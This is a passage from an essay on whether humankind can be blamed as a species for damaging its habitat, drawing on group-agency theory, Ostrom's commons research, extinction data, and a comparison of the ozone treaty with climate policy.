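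The murderer example also depends on one person having done both the good and the bad. If one person commits a murder and five strangers each save a life, nobody holds the murder against the strangers. Similarly, a slash that ruins one painting doesn't ruin the whole gallery. To treat a species like a single painting, Svoboda needs to show that its members are connected closely enough for what one does to count for or against the others.

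### Benatar's dangerous species

Benatar's misanthropic argument avoids this difficulty because it concerns the harm that a new human will probably do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this harm must be likely and significant, but not every member of the species has to be dangerous. The argument supports a duty not to have children, but it doesn't imply that anyone should kill existing humans or stop other people from having children. Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, holds that this duty is "very rarely if ever defeated" by other considerations.

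His figures are mostly about animals. Humans slaughter over 63 billion land animals a year for food, between eight and nine for every person alive when he wrote, and kill roughly 100 billion aquatic animals. He estimates that an average meat eater will consume at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. He answers the objection that humans also achieve great things by saying that most humans couldn't achieve them, so exceptional people are a poor guide to the species. That seems fair, but the same reasoning applies to exceptionally bad people, and much of his evidence concerns mass killings, which most humans never organise.

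Benatar's argument relies on a very broad category, "human", to predict harm. Prospective parents usually know more about their child than that it will be human, including roughly how rich it will be, where it will live and whether it will grow up eating meat. According to the encyclopedia, carbon dioxide emissions per person are lower in developing countries, though birth rates there tend to be higher. If the duty depends on expected harm, it should be much stronger for some parents than for others, and for a few it might be very weak. Benatar can reply that even a poor vegetarian's child will do some harm and may have richer descendants. But he would then be arguing from forecasts about particular families, with species membership as only one piece of evidence among several.

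### What makes a group an agent

A company can sign a contract or change its mind, and people blame it when it breaks the law. If humankind were an agent in the same way, judging it would be no stranger than judging an oil company. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give the standard account of such agents in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that any agent, whether a person, a robot or a committee, has beliefs about the world and aims for it, and can act to change the world when it doesn't match those aims. To be an agent, a group needs some procedure for forming beliefs and aims as a group and for getting its members to act on them.

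| Condition | A fishing cooperative | Humankind |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs as a group | It adopts a report on the fish stocks | In part: governments jointly approve summaries of climate science |
| Aims as a group | It votes for a catch limit | In part: nearly all states have signed treaties on climate and biodiversity |
| Ability to act on them | It can fine or expel a member who overfishes | Very little: no body can make states comply, and the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice |

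Humankind therefore has some of the makings of a group agent but mostly lacks the ability to act as one. It has had these makings for only a few decades. In 1800, no organization could even claim to state what humankind believed about the atmosphere.

List and Pettit show why a group can't simply adopt the majority views of its members. Suppose the species on Svoboda's planet has three blocs of equal size, and each thinks the species should act only if the danger is real and the remedy is affordable.

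| Bloc | Is the danger real? | Is the remedy affordable? | Should the species act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A probe that intercepted the planet's opinion polls would find that most members of the species accept the danger, most think the remedy is affordable, and most refuse to act. A single person who gave these answers would be very confused or very callous. Yet every member is consistent, and none has chosen to allow a catastrophe they believed they could afford to prevent. A group agent needs some way of settling such conflicts, such as voting only on whether the danger is real and whether the remedy is affordable, then doing what the results imply.

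Some agents, such as dogs, do not deserve blame for what they do. List and Pettit say that to deserve blame, an agent must face a choice between better and worse options, be able to understand which is which, and control what it chooses. Governments and large companies often meet all three conditions. Humankind faces a choice only in a loose sense, and it does not control what it chooses, for the same reason that it is not an agent.

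Virginia Held suggested in a 1970 paper that an unorganised collection of people can be to blame for not forming a group that could act. She imagined seven strangers in a subway car, one of whom attacks another while the rest look on. No passenger can safely stop the attack alone, but several together could, and obviously should. Held's argument is perhaps the best basis for blaming a species that isn't a group agent. But it fits humankind imperfectly, because the passengers can see each other and need only a few seconds to agree. Eight billion people need institutions, which take decades to build and which powerful members can obstruct.

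### How people can destroy what they all want to keep

A group may destroy its habitat even when every member prefers a healthy one. Suppose ten households live beside a wood. Each can cut firewood there or spare the wood by buying fuel elsewhere, which costs 3. Each household that spares the wood makes it healthier, which is worth 1 to every household, including itself. The table shows what one household gets, depending on what the others do.

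| Other households sparing the wood | Payoff for sparing it | Payoff for cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |

Each household gets 7 if all ten spare the wood and nothing if all ten cut, so they all prefer the healthy wood. But a household gains 2 by cutting, whatever the others do. If they all follow their own interests, the wood disappears, and an observer who judged them by the bare hillside might wrongly conclude that they hadn't wanted to keep it.

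This supports the objection that few people choose the outcome. Each household chose only its own share of the cutting, not the bare hillside. They are still at fault, because when a household cuts, it saves 3 for itself and its neighbours lose 9 between them. But their fault is a fairly ordinary selfishness about firewood, and it would be misleading to say that the ten of them decided to destroy the wood. Greed, Svoboda's explanation for the planet in his story, isn't the whole problem, because a household that spares the wood alone ends up 2 worse off and the other nine cut the wood anyway.

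The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people can share a resource without ruining it, even without private ownership or government control. Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) had made ruin seem almost inevitable in such cases. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) described communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to enforce it.

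At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers had fought over the best places to set their nets. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a lottery. Each September they drew lots for named fishing spots, and then every boat moved along one spot a day so all of them got a turn at the good ones. Cheating was easy to detect because if a fisher took someone else's spot, its rightful user was usually already on the way there.

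In the lasting arrangements, it was clear who could use the resource, the users helped make the rules, somebody checked that people obeyed them, and penalties began small and rose for repeat offenders. In the example of the wood, a fine of 3 for cutting would be enough to deter it. A household that cut while the other nine spared the wood would get 6 instead of 9, which is less than the 7 it would get by sparing it. Even entirely selfish households would have reason to vote for the fine.

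Ostrom also described failures, including two other Turkish fisheries, and because she looked for lasting successes, her cases can't show how common success is. It is also unclear how well the method works for a whole species. In 1999 she and four colleagues warned in the journal *Science* that global resources are harder to manage, because there are far more users with less in common, change is faster, and states generally have to agree to a rule before it binds them. Still, her cases count against treating a ruined commons as characteristic of the species, since people with the same biology kept a pasture going in one place and wrecked a fishery in another.

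### Who does the damage

People contribute unequally to environmental harm, and Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg see this as a reason not to blame the species at all. In *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014), they criticised the story that usually accompanies the term "Anthropocene", a proposed name for a geological epoch in which humans dominate the planet. The story runs from the discovery of fire to the burning of coal and presents climate change as a natural result of human development. Malm and Hornborg objected that a small group of British factory owners adopted steam power for their own advantage, without the consent of the rest of humanity. All humans can use fire, so that ability can't explain why only some of them built a coal economy.

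They noted that in 2008 the rich capitalist countries had 18.8 per cent of the world's population but had produced 72.7 per cent of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850. More recent studies also account for inequality within countries. Lucas Chancel estimated in *Nature Sustainability* in 2022 that the top tenth of emitters caused 48 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2019, and the bottom half 12 per cent. On average, someone in the top tenth therefore emitted about 20 times as much as someone in the bottom half.

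The gap is even wider if owners, rather than consumers, are held responsible for their companies' emissions. The *World Inequality Report 2026* attributes 77 per cent of the emissions from privately owned capital to the richest tenth of people, 41 per cent to the richest 1 per cent and only 3 per cent to the poorer half. Which count is fairer depends on how much control one thinks shareholders have compared with customers. An observer cannot use either count to treat "humans emit too much" as true of most humans.

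Malm and Hornborg in effect offer a confinement strategy. It is much better than blaming psychopaths because it attributes the damage to people who can be identified and counted. Svoboda partly accepts it, saying that relatively well-off people drive most of the ecological catastrophe and that it is unjust to make the poor bear the burden. But his argument for misanthropy depends on atrocities in which a great many humans take part, and by these figures climate change is a weaker example than factory farming.

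The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty defended talking about humanity as a species in *The Climate of History* (2009). He accepted that rich countries bear most of the responsibility for climate change, but argued that a history of capitalism is not a complete explanation, because human life depends on a range of temperatures and on other species under any economic system. He added that the rich would have no lifeboats. Malm and Hornborg replied that they will have them as long as there are human societies, and pointed to how differently rich and poor neighbourhoods fared when hurricanes hit American cities. Malm and Hornborg seem to be right, at least for any warming that societies survive.

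In 2014, Chakrabarty asked his readers to imagine a world with the same population, the same cheap fossil fuels and a much fairer distribution of wealth. It would be more just, he wrote, but its climate crisis would be worse, because more people would consume more. By Chancel's figures, if everyone emitted as much as the average member of the top tenth, total emissions would be nearly five times what they were in 2019. China's emissions per person have passed the European Union's, so people outside the old industrial countries will evidently burn coal when it makes them richer.

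It would be unfair to blame a poor farmer in Mali for emissions he would have produced if he had been rich, but it is fair to consider them when predicting what will happen if his country grows rich on coal. Malm and Hornborg are more persuasive than Chakrabarty about who deserves blame, but less persuasive about what to expect.

### A verdict needs more than a forecast

Whether a whole species can be judged depends on the kind of judgement. Svoboda says his claim is about badness, not responsibility. Even if a philosophical argument showed that nobody is ever responsible for anything, he thinks a genocide would still be morally bad and the people who carried it out would still have been hateful or greedy. This kind of judgement doesn't require the species to be a group agent. It is more like calling a city corrupt, which describes how things generally work there. But it does require evidence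 that failings such as greed are widespread. If it didn't refer to such failings, it would also apply to the rodents that overran their planet in Svoboda's other example.

Blaming humankind as a unit is much harder to justify, because it has never been able to make decisions as one. The blame has to fall on agents that can decide, such as governments, companies and people, in proportion to what they knew and controlled. Their blame may not account for all the harm. Norlock follows the philosopher Claudia Card, who held that an institution can be evil when people with the power to change it could foresee that its normal working would cause intolerable injustice, even if none of them is malicious. Norlock thinks this justifies a negative judgement of humanity that doesn't reduce to blaming particular individuals. That is reasonable if the judgement means that human institutions are terrible,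 but it doesn't make everyone who lives under them guilty.

Even people who agree that humanity has failed can disagree about whether to condemn it. *Virtuous Misanthropes* describes a woman who kicks a pigeon out of her way and swears at a bystander who objects. One misanthrope may see her as a troubled person who needs help, while another may see her as a corrupt person who could have done better. The article holds that humanity's failures can rationally support either attitude. If so, even a complete record of damage can't settle how much blame the species deserves.

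Predicting what a group will do doesn't require treating it as an agent. A traffic engineer can predict that a road will jam on Friday afternoon without attributing any intention to the traffic. She needs only a pattern that has held for a long time and some reason to think it will continue. Likewise, anyone who knows the ten households' payoffs can predict that the wood will run out, whether or not the households form an agent.

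Cooper's claim that human failings are entrenched is therefore at least as useful for forecasting as for condemning. Cooper himself uses it to forecast, and thinks the failings are too entrenched to allow optimism about the future of animals. In a later book, quoted by Public Seminar (2024), he writes that a selfish and greedy society "does not have the moral resources to reform itself". He is also doubtful about "radicalism", meaning large projects to remake human character or society.

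But a society may not need moral resources to change what it does. In Ostrom's account of Törbel, the villagers had a rule about winter feed and an official who profited from enforcing it, and their pasture lasted for more than four centuries. The account doesn't depend on the villagers having become less greedy than their ancestors. An observer who knew they were selfish but didn't know about the rule would have wrongly expected them to ruin the pasture.

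## What humans did before and after they knew

The villagers of Törbel could see when their pasture was running short of grass, but for most of their history, humans had no similar way to see their effect on the rest of their habitat. A moral verdict therefore has to separate the damage people did when they could not have known about it from the damage they did after they had read reports of it.

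### The large mammals of the ice age

Fifty thousand years ago, Australia had marsupials as heavy as a rhinoceros, the Americas had ground sloths the size of elephants, and mammoths grazed across northern Eurasia. By about 10,000 years ago, nearly all of them were gone, along with much of the other megafauna, which Aarhus University defines as animals weighing at least 45 kilograms. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts at least 161 lost mammal species. The heaviest animals fared worst. Nautilus' *What happened to ancient megafauna* reports that 46 species of megaherbivore, plant-eaters weighing a tonne or more, died out. Only 11 survive, including the elephants.

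Researchers have argued for decades about whether people or the climate killed the megafauna. Svenning and colleagues conclude that the evidence strongly supports a dominant role for humans and is inconsistent with climate as a substantial cause. They cite, among other evidence, that the losses came at or after people's arrival in many separate places and at very different dates. The species that died out also bred slowly, so they could not easily replace the animals that hunters took. ScienceAlert's *Humans to blame for megafauna extinctions new study suggests* reports that the extinctions were just as severe where the climate stayed stable as where it did not.

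The end of the ice age changed the climate on both the mainland and the islands, but ground sloths survived in Cuba and Hispaniola for thousands of years after the mainland species had died out. They disappeared only after people reached the islands.

The other side points out that archaeologists have found few sites where people clearly killed the extinct species, particularly outside North America and northern Eurasia. In 2021 Mathew Stewart, Christopher Carleton and Huw Groucutt reported that megafauna in North America declined as temperatures fell, with no clear link to the size of the human population. Other researchers think people finished off species that a changing climate had already weakened. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (Stewart, Peters and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature systematically because it has grown so large. The worldwide pattern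 seems very hard to explain without humans, but climate may well have mattered for particular species, so blaming hunters for the extinction of a given animal requires evidence about that animal.

Even if hunters caused every one of these extinctions, they probably could not have known it. Suppose a region holds 10,000 giant sloths, whose numbers can grow by 3 per cent a year, and hunters kill 4 per cent a year. The population shrinks by about 1 per cent annually. Over 40 years of hunting, one person would see it fall by a third, and could easily attribute that to bad luck or to the herds moving elsewhere. At that rate the last sloths would die after about 850 years, when nobody could remember how many there had once been. The hunters intended each kill, but the extinction was a side effect that no one could have foreseen, so it would be harsh to blame them for it.

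### The habitat today

In 2009 Johan Rockström and other scientists proposed nine "planetary boundaries", which are limits on things like carbon dioxide in the air, forest clearing and fertiliser flowing into water. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany now assesses them every year. Its latest assessment, the Planetary Health Check (2026), finds that humans have crossed seven of the nine. Thompson (2026), in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*, reports that all seven are at their worst recorded values.

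*Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) places four of the nine boundaries in the high-risk zone: climate change, the integrity of the living world, the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals. It places three more in a zone of increasing risk: the loss of natural land, changes to fresh water, and ocean acidification. Only the ozone layer and aerosols (fine particles in the air) remain within safe limits, although aerosols exceed them in some regions, including South Asia. According to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026), these are the only two that have improved over the past decade. The same article reports that between January 2023 and September 2025, about 84 per cent of the world's coral reef area experienced enough heat to cause bleaching.

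Crossing a boundary does not mean collapse will follow. The Earth scientist Katherine Richardson, whom Thompson quotes, compares it to high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but does not guarantee one. Where to set a boundary is partly a judgement about acceptable risk, and some ecologists criticise the practice. José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued in 2018 that nobody has found a global threshold for biodiversity loss, so any boundary for it is arbitrary. An observer can accept that criticism and still use the underlying measurements, which show how far conditions have moved and in which direction.

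Thompson explains that the assessment compares each measure with conditions before industry, roughly in the mid-nineteenth century. Most of the megafauna had disappeared long before then, so a habitat already missing its mammoths and giant sloths counts as healthy. A judge who used a baseline from 50,000 years earlier would give the species a worse score.

The weight of the world's mammals gives a rough idea of how much of the habitat one species now uses. In 2023 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues published these estimates in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*:

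| Mammals | Total weight (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Livestock and other domestic mammals | 630 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 |

Wild mammals make up less than 6 per cent of the total weight of mammals. The world's pet and stray dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals. A later paper from the same group estimates that in 1850 wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly the same as humans and their animals. The total weight of wild mammals has since fallen by more than half, with much of the loss due to whaling, while that of humans and their animals has grown more than fivefold.

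Weight is a crude proxy because deer and wild boar add far more to it than rare species do. If deer replaced every endangered antelope, the total might not change. But weight can also reflect population losses that extinction counts miss, since a species can lose 99 per cent of its members without going extinct.

### Counting extinctions

Biologists disagree about how fast species are going extinct. Kristen Saban and John Wiens analysed 912 species of plants and animals that have gone extinct in the past 500 years. University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* reports that the extinction rate in many groups has fallen from an earlier peak. Most of the losses behind gloomy projections happened on islands, where people had introduced invasive species such as rats, whereas the greatest threat now is habitat destruction. Saban and Wiens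 therefore argue that claims of a current mass extinction may rest on shaky assumptions.

A rough calculation shows what their count implies. By the figure in *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on earth* (2025), conservationists have formally assessed only about 7.5 per cent of known plants and animals, or some 160,000 species. If 912 of those disappeared over 500 years, the rate is

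912 / (160,000 × 500) ≈ 11 extinctions per million species per year

Whether 11 is alarming depends on the natural rate. In a 2015 study of vertebrates, Gerardo Ceballos and colleagues used a deliberately high natural rate of 2, which would make the recent rate about six times normal. Jurriaan de Vos and colleagues put the natural rate nearer 0.1 in the same year, which would make the recent rate more than a hundred times normal. The 912 species are less than 1 per cent of those assessed, while palaeontologists usually reserve the term "mass extinction" for the loss of about three-quarters of species.

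The argument extends to genera, which are groups of closely related species. In 2023 Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich reported that 73 genera of land vertebrates had died out since 1500, about 35 times the expected rate, and called the loss a mutilation of the tree of life. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) object that land vertebrates are a small part of life. They searched more widely and found 102 extinct genera, according to Discover.

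Others think the official lists badly understate the losses. Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine argued in 2022 that the lists cover birds and mammals well but invertebrates hardly at all. Extrapolating from land snails, they estimated that between 7.5 and 13 per cent of all known species may have gone extinct since 1500, which is at least 150,000 species rather than the 912 listed. The estimate could be much too high, because so many snail species live on single islands, which may make them unusually vulnerable. But arthropods make up about three-quarters of animal species and biologists have barely studied most of them, so many extinctions could have gone unrecorded.

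The apparent slowdown in extinctions also has more than one explanation. Conservation has saved some species, and the most vulnerable island species died out early. But assessors wait for thorough searches before they declare a species extinct, so the last few decades will always look better than they were. Species can also take a century to die out after most of their forest is cleared.

Saban and Wiens do not present the slowdown as reassuring. Wiens warns that "past extinctions do not reflect current and future threats", and if the causes have changed, past extinction rates are a poor guide to those threats, whether they were rising or falling. In Mongabay's *A slowdown not salvation* (2025), Saban objects to comparing the present with an asteroid strike mainly because the comparison makes the problem seem insurmountable.

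The change of cause also matters to the moral verdict. Sailors who let rats ashore in 1700 had little idea what the rats would do to flightless birds, whereas a company that clears rainforest today can look up what lives there. The total for the past 500 years includes both kinds of damage, so it overstates how much of the damage people did knowingly, even if it understates the damage overall.

### The ozone layer

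Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were introduced to make refrigerators safer. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Around 1930 chemists in the United States introduced CFCs as a replacement that was neither toxic nor flammable, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam as well. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock reported finding one of them throughout the air over the Atlantic, and saw no conceivable hazard in it.

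A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs threatened the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and harm crops and plankton.

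The industry resisted. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the theory but advertised in 1975 that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. By the end of the decade the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had restricted CFCs in spray cans. World production dipped, then recovered as other uses grew. DuPont gave up its search for substitutes around 1980, when stricter rules began to look unlikely.

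In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in CFCs. Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted. On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. They acted before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. The decisive results, from research aircraft that flew into it, became public two weeks later.

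Early in March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March, a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere too, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. An observer who relied on the promise in DuPont's 1975 advertisement would eventually have been right, but only after thirteen years in which the company had opposed most restrictions.

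Governments tightened the treaty quickly. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. In 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996, with poorer countries following by 2010. Every country has joined the treaty. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the head of the United Nations Ozone Secretariat said that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out.

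The atmosphere has recovered slowly because CFCs last for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the hole appeared. According to the 2022 scientific assessment it cites, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has so far appeared only as an executive summary, with the core report due at the end of 2026.

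The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators assumed only 0.5 per cent would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that leaks of these substances, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

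The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to whether the treaty has worked. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite monitoring began in 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica.

Industry replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which do less harm to ozone, and then with HFCs, which don't harm it but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol in Kigali to cut HFCs. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) repeats an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

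Enforcement is imperfect. In 2018 scientists discovered that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The gap between reported and measured HFC-23 emissions has been harder to close. At the Kigali meeting in November 2026, governments encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

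### The climate since 1990

Scientists understood the basic mechanism of global warming much earlier than they understood the threat to ozone. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Charles Keeling's measurements showed by the 1960s that the gas was accumulating in the atmosphere. No government could easily claim ignorance after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published its first report in 1990.

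Svoboda quotes the report's "business-as-usual" scenario, in which greenhouse gases would reach the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide between 2025 and 2050. The forecast has been accurate so far. By the American government's index, the long-lived greenhouse gases in the air in 2023 had the same warming effect as about 534 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Twice the pre-industrial level is about 560, which the air will reach in the early 2030s at the recent rate of increase.

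Oil, coal, car and other companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose compulsory emissions cuts. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed in 2023 that scientists at the oil company Exxon had predicted warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company emphasised doubt in public. Svoboda calls coordinated efforts of this kind "climate obstructionism" and argues that they are evil in the full sense, because the people behind them are educated and know the likely damage. He does not say the same of everyone they misled.

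Concerns about cost and fairness also led to opposition that did not depend on deception. In July 1997 the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from limits.

In 1992 governments signed a framework convention whose stated aim was to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut emissions by about 5 per cent on average, but the United States never ratified it, and developing countries had no targets. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country promised to help keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Each country set its own contribution, much as countries had set their own versions of the Aichi targets.

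Humans' measured record on carbon dioxide is poor. Fossil fuels released about 23 billion tonnes of it in 1990, and the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, projected a record of about 38 billion for 2025. In 1987, the year of the Montreal Protocol, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere passed 350 parts per million, which many scientists consider a safe limit. Thompson puts the latest value at 426 and adds that the United Nations acknowledged in September 2026 that warming will exceed 1.5 °C.

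The United Nations Environment Programme reports each year on how countries' climate pledges compare with emissions trends. In November 2025, it estimated that total greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 were equivalent to 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 2.3 per cent more than the year before. It projected warming this century of about 2.8 °C under existing policies and 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries fully kept their pledges. Those pledges would cut emissions in 2035 by about 15 per cent from their 2019 level, but keeping warming below 2 °C would require a 35 per cent cut.

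Ten years earlier, though, the same programme had projected warming of 3 to 3.5 °C. The IPCC found that emissions grew by 1.3 per cent a year in the 2010s, down from 2.1 per cent in the 2000s. Britain has cut the emissions produced on its own territory by about half since 1990, although it now imports more goods whose production emits carbon in other countries. Svoboda acknowledges some progress, including the growth of renewable energy, but thinks it falls far short of what is needed, and the figures support both points.

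### Why the responses differed

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the two treaties in a 2007 article, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, using estimates of their costs and benefits to the United States. The American government had estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost 21 billion dollars and bring benefits of about 3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Economists had estimated that Kyoto would cost the country 325 billion dollars and bring it benefits of 12 billion.

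| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the remedy to the United States | 21 billion dollars, far below the expected benefit | 325 billion dollars for Kyoto, far above the expected benefit at home |
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies, with DuPont making about a quarter of the world's CFCs | Thousands of companies and billions of users, with fossil fuels supplying about four-fifths of the world's energy |
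| Visibility of the harm | A hole that satellites could map every spring | Gradual warming, hard to separate from ordinary weather for decades |
| Substitutes | Available for most uses within a few years | Expensive in 1990, cheap for electricity by the 2020s, still costly for steel, cement and aviation |

The government's figures also implied that the United States, the world's largest economy, would have gained almost 1.4 trillion dollars even if it had cut CFCs on its own, or about 65 dollars for each dollar it spent. Over ozone, it therefore did not face the problem of the ten households beside the wood, each of which lost by sparing it, whatever the others did. Under Kyoto, it could expect to get back about 4 cents for each dollar it spent. These figures depend on uncertain estimates. The benefits of saving the ozone layer run far into the twenty-second century, the Kyoto figure ignores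 benefits to everyone outside the United States, and many economists now expect climate change to do much more damage than they expected then.

The ozone and climate efforts still differ greatly in scale. At Kigali in November 2026, governments agreed on 695 million dollars for the ozone treaty's fund over three years, nearly half of it left over from earlier contributions. In 2024 they had set a goal of 300 billion dollars a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035, about 1,300 times as much per year. The first sum comes from governments and the second may include private money, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

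It was easier to end CFC production because the decision rested with a handful of companies. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to sell their replacements, whereas an oil company has no comparable second business.

How visible the damage was probably mattered less than people tend to assume. Pictures of the ozone hole frightened the public, but several countries had restricted CFCs in spray cans years before anyone found the hole, and negotiators in Montreal worked mainly from predictions. Climate change is now fairly visible, and researchers have linked many recent heatwaves to it, but emissions have kept rising.

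Whether substitutes are available depends partly on policy. DuPont stopped looking for alternatives to CFCs when regulation seemed unlikely and resumed when it seemed likely again. The cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, after governments such as Germany's had paid high prices for solar power when it made little commercial sense. Governments in 1990 could fairly complain that clean energy was expensive, but most of them spent little on making it cheaper, which is harder to excuse.

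All four differences favoured the ozone layer, so two cases cannot show how much each one mattered. But they do show that humans are not completely indifferent to what they do to the planet or incapable of acting together, since they gave up CFCs at some cost, persuaded every country in the world to join a treaty, and then tightened it repeatedly.

Cost explains both outcomes better. In the earlier example of the dirty fuel, *v* was the most a species would pay to prevent a unit of damage. Humans gave up CFCs, so their *v* is above zero, but their slow response to climate change suggests it is not very high. The comparison is loose, because the harms differ and the people who would pay for a remedy are often not the ones who would suffer without it. Many people might pay a lot to protect the climate but have no say over a power station.

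A high cost can explain a failure without excusing it. Svoboda allows that if avoiding catastrophe proved beyond human abilities, the result would be "tragic rather than morally obscene". The IPCC's 2022 estimates do not suggest that it is beyond them. Limiting warming to 2 °C would leave the world economy 1.3 to 2.7 per cent smaller in 2050 than it would otherwise be, before counting the benefits of less warming, and the economy should at least double over the period. That resembles the substantial but manageable cost on the planet in Svoboda's story. In Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025), Rockström cites the recovery of the ozone layer as evidence that "failure is a choice". For a rich government or an oil company, it often has been. That is harder to say of humankind, which cannot choose as a unit, or of a poor country that could not have paid for the alternatives.

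The ozone case is also weaker evidence of concern for other species than it seems. Most of the benefits that persuaded the American government were human lives saved from skin cancer. The treaty protected plankton and penguins as well, but it does not show what people would have paid to protect them alone.

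## From past damage to future conduct

Humanity has responded slowly to climate change. We would expect roughly the same response from a species that doesn't care about its habitat and from one that cares but can't get its members to act together. A species' record helps us tell which kind it is only to the extent that the two kinds would have behaved differently.

### What a record of damage shows

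Statisticians measure how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose a dog barks at 90 per cent of burglars and 80 per cent of postmen. The ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1, so a bark hardly helps the owner decide who is at the door. If the dog barked at only 10 per cent of postmen, the ratio would be 9, and a bark would be much stronger evidence of a burglar.

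Suppose an observer, before looking at a species' planet, considers three hypotheses equally likely: the species is indifferent to its habitat, it cares but does not know the harm it does, or it cares and understands the harm but cannot coordinate. The observer first sees that the habitat is badly damaged, and later that the damage has continued after the species learned the cause and the remedy. The probabilities of the evidence in this table are invented.

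| Hypothesis | Probability of damage | Belief after seeing damage | Probability that damage continues | Belief after seeing it continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Caring but ignorant | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Caring but unable to coordinate | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.41 |

To get the first column of beliefs, the observer divides each probability of damage by the sum of all three, so the figure for indifference is 0.95/2.55. For the last column, the observer multiplies each of those beliefs by the probability that damage continues, and again divides by the total. (The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

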